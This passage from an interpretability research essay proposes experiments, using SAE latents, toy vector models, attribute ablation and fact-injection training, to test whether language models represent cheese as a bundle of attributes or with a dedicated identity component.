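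Failed steering is ambiguous too, because the latent may point in slightly the wrong direction. J-lens directions may also be slightly off. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP layers respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. But some of the middle layers responded even more strongly to the SAE latents that best matched the J-lens. The directions the model actually uses may therefore be closer to those latents than to the direction for any single word.

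## Tests that would tell the two pictures apart, worked on cheese

Public SAEs contain plenty of latents for cheese, so there is no shortage of material for testing the two pictures. Neuronpedia lists these, among others:

| Model and layer | Latent | Label | Some of the tokens it promotes | Share of tokens that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | no. 16933 | mentions of cheese and its various forms | cheese, "heddar", yogurt, dairy | 0.018% |
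| GPT-2 small, layer 3 | a broader food latent | food and cooking, particularly cheese | "oots", "ailable", "ettes" | 0.657% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | no. 8795 | cheese varieties, especially cheddar | cheese, "clair", "heddar", Angus | 0.025% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | no. 8118 | mentions of cheese | "cloth", cheese, sandwiches, fries | 0.030% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | no. 1554 | cheese and related dairy products | cheese, fromage, cheddar, Käse | 0.231% |
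| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | no. 1315 | cheese maturation and aging | ripening, rind, maturation, mold | 0.018% |

The promoted tokens are the ones whose scores would rise most if the latent's direction were added to the model's final vector. To find them, researchers multiply the direction by the matrix that produces the scores. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* explores this method. The token "heddar" is the end of "Cheddar".

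The SAE for layer 0 works on the residual stream before any layer has added to it, when the stream holds only the token's embedding and its position. Neither depends on context, so latent 16933 is a latent for words. By layer 10 of GPT-2's twelve layers, the promoted tokens include several that often come after "cheese", as in "cheesecloth" and "cheese sandwiches".

The broader food latent is active about 26 times as often as latent 8795, and the tokens it promotes are unrelated to food. A list of promoted tokens covers only a latent's direct effect on the output, so the broader latent could still affect the output through later layers. *Query Lens* extends the token-listing method to include these indirect effects.

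The latent for ageing promotes "ripening" and "rind" but not "cheese", so it looks like a feature for the attribute "aged". But its labels mention only cheese, not whisky or ham, so it doesn't fit either picture neatly.

The SAE that contains latent 1554 also has a dairy latent, which promotes "milk" and "cream". A model that represents cheese as a bundle of attributes could produce both latents, and so could a model with a separate variable for cheese. The dairy latent is active on only 0.085% of tokens, so it can be active on at most 37% of the tokens that activate the cheese latent. The cheese latent may have absorbed dairy, or it may often be weakly active on text about other things.

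The labels can be wrong. One latent in layer 5 of GPT-2 has two labels, "Parmesan cheese" and the word "mes". Most of the tokens it promotes complete a word after an "s", as in "philos-ophical" and "adoles-cence", so it probably responds to unfinished words like "Parmes-". Another Parmesan latent, in layer 9, is active four times as often as the layer 10 latent for cheese in general. It promotes "lay", "odied" and "adena", which suggests it responds to word beginnings such as "Par" and "Pas" (parlay, parodied, Pasadena). A newer SAE, for Gemma 3 12B, has a latent labelled "cheese and seaweed". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that the usual labelling methods assume every latent has a meaning, although some may have roles that come only from how the SAE was trained.

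Even a perfect label would leave the main question open, as a small calculation shows.

### Two toy models of cheese

Give dairy, solid, salty and aged perpendicular directions of length one. In the first toy model, cheese is a pure bundle. In the second, it also has an identity component $i$, perpendicular to all four:

$$c_1 = 0.5\,(d + s + t + a) \qquad\qquad c_2 = 0.4\,(d + s + t + a) + 0.6\,i$$

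Here $d$, $s$, $t$ and $a$ stand for dairy, solid, salty and aged. Both vectors have length one, since 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 4 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 1. An SAE could learn a latent along either vector, and both latents could activate on the same texts, promote the same tokens and receive the same label.

The models differ on foods that have the attributes without being cheese, or the reverse. Suppose each food has the same strength as cheese on every attribute they share, and ignore everything else about it. Its dot product with the cheese direction is then:

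| Food | Attributes | Pure bundle | With identity component |
|---|---|---|---|
| mature cheddar | all four | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| smen | all four | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| aged vegan cheese | solid, salty, aged | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cured ham | solid, salty, aged | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| fresh mozzarella | dairy, solid | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| unsalted butter | dairy, solid | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Smen, the aged butter, scores higher than vegan cheese in the first model and lower in the second. A reversed ranking is a convenient test because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it can miss a small identity component. In the second model, smen's score is 0.36 lower because it lacks the identity component, and vegan cheese's is 0.16 lower because it lacks dairy. The ranking therefore reverses only if the identity component's square is larger than that of one attribute. With four equal attributes, the identity component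 has to make up more than a fifth of the squared length.

Comparing matched pairs is a more sensitive test. Mozzarella and unsalted butter have the same attributes on this list, so a pure bundle gives them equal scores, while even a small identity component gives mozzarella a higher score.

### Foods that separate cheese from its attributes

The tests that follow are proposals. Researchers have run similar ones on animals, countries and invented words, but apparently not on cheese.

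To run this test on a real model, researchers could put many foods into the same set of sentences, average the activation vectors for each food, and score each average along the direction for cheddar. The direction should not come from a classifier trained to separate cheese from butter, because that classifier would use whatever separates the two and could succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check for memorisation, which is to give words random labels and see how well a probe learns them.

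The main confound is an attribute missing from the list. For example, mozzarella might score higher than butter because it is stretchy or goes on pizza. One control is to use many pairs that differ in different ways, such as feta and salted butter, or Parmesan and cured ham. If the cheese scores higher by a similar margin each time, a missing attribute is a less likely explanation, unless all cheeses share it. Vegan cheese is of limited use as a test case because its name includes the word "cheese" and the model may not count it as cheese.

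Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran a closely related test on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are, using an invented word so that the models could not already know the answer. They then compared members of a category with similar things outside it. For instance, a bee is more similar to the category of birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), by a measure based on human judgements.

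With this measure, the models gave the answer that fits the category 79–85% of the time. On average they extended the property even to less similar members, and all but one model tended not to extend it to similar non-members. Overall similarity alone would be hard-pressed to explain this pattern. But the probability of a "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of the models' activation vector that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". Swapping that part between prompts had the expected effect in 80–85% of cases from a balanced test set, but in only 63–67% when the cases were limited to dissimilar members and similar non-members. They conclude that category and similarity are entangled. Some of the drop may come from cases that the models get wrong even without intervention. The result fits the second toy model,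 where the cheese direction contains attributes and an identity component, at least as well as it fits a pure bundle.

### Separating the food from the word

A component specific to cheese could represent the word rather than the food. To find out, researchers need sentences that use the word without referring to the food, such as "The photographer told them to say cheese" and "She is the big cheese at the bank", and sentences that refer to the food without using the word, such as "She grated Gruyère over the pasta". Each needs a comparison sentence that differs as little as possible, with "say hello", "the big boss" or "grated carrot" substituted for the original phrase.

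A variable for the word should respond to the photographer and the bank but not to the Gruyère, and a variable for the food should do the opposite. Head cheese, a jellied meat, and damson cheese, a fruit preserve, are also useful test cases because they are solid foods with the word in their names. If the supposed identity component is as strong for head cheese as for cheddar, it probably represents the word.

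The result will probably depend on the layer. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-2 small on pairs of sentences that used a word in either the same sense or two different senses, such as "space" for outer space and for a gap between teeth. They checked whether the same latent was the most active both times. SAEs on deeper layers generally separated different meanings better, and SAEs on the attention output did better than those on the MLP or the residual stream. That makes sense, since a model needs attention to connect "cheese" with "photographer". If a cheese latent responds to "say cheese" in layer 2, it may only mean that the model hasn't yet separated the two meanings.

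Cheese names that span several tokens are no longer much of an obstacle. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a J-lens direction for a word from its pieces. When it split 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", the derived direction was closest to the whole word's own direction 98.0–99.8% of the time. Researchers could use the same method to derive a direction for "Gruyère" and compare it with the one for "cheese".

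### Removing the attributes

Researchers could test this by removing all the attribute directions. If the model represents cheese only as a bundle of attributes, nothing should remain that makes it answer questions about cheese. If the representation also has an identity component, the model should still favour answers about cheese over answers about butter or ham.

In the second toy model, the remainder is $0.6\,i$, which gives a cheese reader an input of 0.36 instead of 1. If the reader needs at least 0.5 to respond, the model will fail just as a pure bundle would. So researchers should also scale up the remainder, here by a factor of about 2.8, until the reader gets its usual input. They should do the same to the remainder for butter, to check that scaling up just any remainder doesn't make the model talk about cheese.

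Researchers should also estimate each attribute without using cheese. If they took dairy to be the average of milk, butter, yoghurt and cheese, minus the average of other foods, that direction would include a quarter of cheese's identity component, and removing the direction would remove some of what they are looking for. They should instead estimate dairy from milk, butter and yoghurt, salty from ham and olives, and aged from wine and whisky.

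The list of attributes is bound to be incomplete, but its effect is predictable. Suppose cheese is a pure bundle of 20 equally strong attributes:

| Attributes removed | Squared length left, pure bundle | Squared length left, 36% identity component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 80% | 87% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 68% |
| 16 of 20 | 20% | 49% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | 36% |

With only four attributes on the list, the two cases look much the same. As the list grows, the remainder shrinks towards zero if "cheese" is only features that fire together, and levels off if it also has an identity component. Removing enough directions would eventually destroy any component, but slowly. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, taking out 100 random directions would remove only about 2.4% of an identity component. A remainder that also appears for tofu and yoghurt probably comes from an attribute missing from the list,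 such as "curdled".

Even with a long list, we cannot separate the identity component from a feature that occurs only with cheese, such as rennet, unless some texts mention cheese without rennet or rennet without cheese.

The test also needs controls for damage. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) compares removing a concept with removing a random direction and with removing another learned direction that is active elsewhere in the text. The second comparison is harder to pass, because removing any direction the model uses may do some harm. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) distinguishes between being able to read a concept from a set of directions and being able to remove those directions while sparing other concepts. So after the removal, the model should still be able to identify the text as a recipe.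 Researchers would also have to remove the attributes at every token and in every later layer, since attention could otherwise bring them back from an earlier mention of cheese.

### Whether readers for different facts share a direction

A remainder shows at most that the model has something specific to cheese. Later layers may not use it. They may also treat cheese as one thing when there is no remainder, as in Bushnaq's elephant example. Testing this requires examining how later layers use the model's representation of cheese.

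For a question $k$ about cheese with the correct answer $y_k$, one can calculate how the answer's score changes with the activation vector $h$ for "cheese", averaged over different wordings:

$$r_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\, \text{score}(y_k)}{\partial h}\right]$$

The vector $r_k$ approximates the direction that the model reads to answer the question. Suppose one question is about what cheese is made from and another is about what grows on it when it is left too long. If the model reads only attributes, the first direction should be close to dairy and the second close to aged, with a cosine similarity near zero. If it reads cheese as a unit for both questions, the similarity should be near one. If each reader responds equally to its own attribute and to $c_1$, the bundle as a whole, the similarity is 0.67.

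Facts about cheese that don't follow from its attributes can't tell the two pictures apart on their own. For example, people in Gloucestershire roll a cheese down a hill every year and chase it, and cartoon mousetraps are baited with cheese. Both facts have to attach to cheese as a whole, so the parts of the model that read them out would share a direction in either toy model. Such facts help only if one also checks whether the shared direction has a part outside the attributes.

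All the questions are about food, so their readers may share a direction for food in general. To control for this, researchers can ask the same questions about bread and about butter, then check whether the readers for two facts about cheese resemble each other more than a reader for cheese resembles one for bread.

Some evidence suggests that models share readers across subjects. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that for some kinds of fact, a single linear map turns the vector for a subject into the answer. For other kinds, the model knew the facts but no such map worked, so failing to find a shared direction by linear methods does little to show that none exists. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to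 the subjects of all the others, using 79 kinds of fact and three models. Maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on the others' subjects in the model GPT-J. Maps that involve countries also formed a group.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations. This favours the view that models hold attributes in the same form for many kinds of subject, so a map for "country" might work on both cheeses and cities. It is weaker evidence against a dedicated representation of cheese, because the model may have looked up the country from a single variable in an earlier layer, as with the cities in RAVEL. Repeating the test in earlier layers would help rule this out.

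### Teaching the model one new fact

Researchers could also create a reader by training a model on an invented fact, for instance that cheese contains a substance called trevulin. They could then test what the reader responds to by asking the model whether other foods contain trevulin.

Suppose a reader with weights $w$ gives the output $w \cdot h$. One step of training on cheese, whose vector is $c$, adds a multiple of $c$ to the weights:

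$$w \to w + \eta\, c$$

The output for another food with vector $x$ then rises by $\eta\,(c \cdot x)$, which is the toy models' score times a constant. If cheese is a pure bundle, the new fact should spread more to smen than to vegan cheese, and the order should reverse if cheese has a large enough identity component. Real training changes many layers at once, so this is only a rough guide.

It does show why "cheddar" is a poor test. The fact should spread to cheddar in both models, since cheddar has the attributes as well as the identity component. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) shows that facts spread this way even when the training text never names a category. The researchers invented eight things with nonsense names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a hierarchy that was visible only in which properties they shared. They mixed sentences about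 these things into the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. One further property was stated only for "bisder", but the models also gave that property a higher probability for "ruper", which belonged to the same group. Without the shared properties, the fact spread no further within the group than outside it.

Shared attributes are therefore enough for a fact to spread. The models may still have formed a variable for each group, since in OLMo 2 1B the researchers could recover the whole hierarchy by clustering the activation vectors. They did not test this by intervening on the vectors. Facts also spread less in larger models given the same amount of training text, perhaps because those models memorise each fact separately. So the trevulin fact failing to reach cheddar in a large model is not strong evidence against a shared representation. A useful control is to teach a second copy of the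 model the same fact about butter and compare how far it spreads to each food.

#### From "cheese" to "fromage"

If the fact spreads to "fromage", the model has attached it to something other than the English word. That could be a single variable for cheese or a bundle of attributes shared by both languages, so the test is better at distinguishing words from concepts than at telling the two pictures apart.

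Failure is again hard to interpret. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of certain subjects from a model's Persian training text and found very limited signs that facts about them carried over from English. Facts about cheese should carry over better, since a model has normally read a lot about "fromage". But *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that models mostly process text in the language of the input, which limits their access to facts they learned in another language. A model might therefore have one variable for cheese and still store the new fact in a way that only English questions can retrieve.

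The opposite error can arise if two names share tokens, because a fact learned under one name can then carry over to the other through the shared spelling. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by inventing 2,048 facts about made-up companies, podcasts and other entities, and writing their names in different scripts, such as Latin and Arabic. The Arabic word for cheese would be a stricter test than "fromage". The control is a fact about cheese that the model already knows in both languages. If the model can't answer a question about that fact in French either, it was unlikely to answer one about the new fact.

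#### A description without the word

The researchers could also ask the model whether trevulin occurs in "the food people make by draining curdled milk and pressing it into wheels". This description should activate a representation of the food but not a representation of the word "cheese".

However, leaving out a word doesn't remove the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this point about emotion research in which a language model wrote stories without naming the emotion. The example for "desperate" is a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and words for these events often appear near "desperate" in text. Directions built only from ordinary word vectors for the names of emotions picked the right emotion out of twelve 28–33% of the time, compared with about 8% by guessing.

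"Curdled", "milk" and "wheels" could suggest cheese in the same way. A control would use the same words in a passage about something else, such as a milk lorry whose wheels are covered in its curdled load. If the model connects trevulin with the lorry as strongly as with the food, it is responding to the vocabulary.

### Repeating the tests across layers and SAEs

Different layers could give different answers. The word "cheese" has its own embedding, so something specific to it will almost certainly remain in layer 0 after the attributes are removed. The last layer also has to distinguish the token "cheese" from all the others. A model could therefore have a component specific to the word in the first and last layers but only a bundle of attributes in between. This makes the middle layers the most informative, and researchers should decide which ones to use before seeing the results.

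Comparing foods is a better way to follow cheese through the layers than tracking one latent. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trained a single SAE on all of a model's layers at once and found that a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, rather than staying on in later layers as expected. If a cheese latent switches off after layer 7, another latent for the same thing may have replaced it. A swap in an early layer could also change the food before the model represents what the question asks about it. Deng and colleagues found that their groups for relations such as "capital" are concentrated in later layers than most of their groups for countries.

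Any test that uses SAE latents should also give the same result with SAEs of other sizes and seeds. A cheese latent that appears every time could still be a merged one, so its presence doesn't distinguish the two pictures. The pictures differ in how much of the latent's direction lies in the span of the attribute latents. In the toy models, that share is 100% of the squared length for a pure bundle and 64% with the identity component.

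Real SAEs are imprecise, so even a pure bundle would fall short of 100%. Researchers could estimate the shortfall by measuring how much of a dairy latent's direction is accounted for by the matching latents from another seed. If that is 70%, then 64% for cheese means very little. Bloom's *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small* provides suitable SAEs for the older GPT-2 small, in several sizes on the same layer, the smallest with 768 latents. Newer models would need their own sets, preferably with several seeds for each size.

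### What each outcome would support

The rows below concern the middle layers unless they mention others, and assume that the controls worked.

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Mozzarella scores no higher than butter, nothing about cheese survives removal of the attributes, and each fact has its own reader | an attribute bundle |
| The same, except that readers for milk and mould share one direction | an attribute bundle that the model reads as a unit |
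| Cheeses beat matched foods, the remainder still produces answers about cheese, and many readers use it | a dedicated representation with an identity component |
| Cheeses beat matched foods, but changing the remainder has no effect on any answer | an identity component that the model does not use |
| The remainder keeps shrinking as the list grows, or also appears for tofu | an attribute missing from the list |
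| The effect appears for "say cheese" and head cheese but not for Gruyère | a variable for the word |
| The new fact reaches cheddar but not smen or butter | an identity component, or an attribute that all cheeses share |
| The new fact reaches cheddar and smen about equally | an attribute bundle |
| The new fact reaches neither cheddar nor "fromage" | memorisation of one sentence pattern, with no verdict on either picture |
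| No direction affects more than one kind of answer, and changing dairy does not affect the others that depend on it | separate parts with no shared variables |
| Something specific to cheese in the first and last layers, but only attributes between them | the word at input and output, and an attribute bundle in the middle |
| The result changes with the SAE's size or seed | a product of the SAE rather than of the model |
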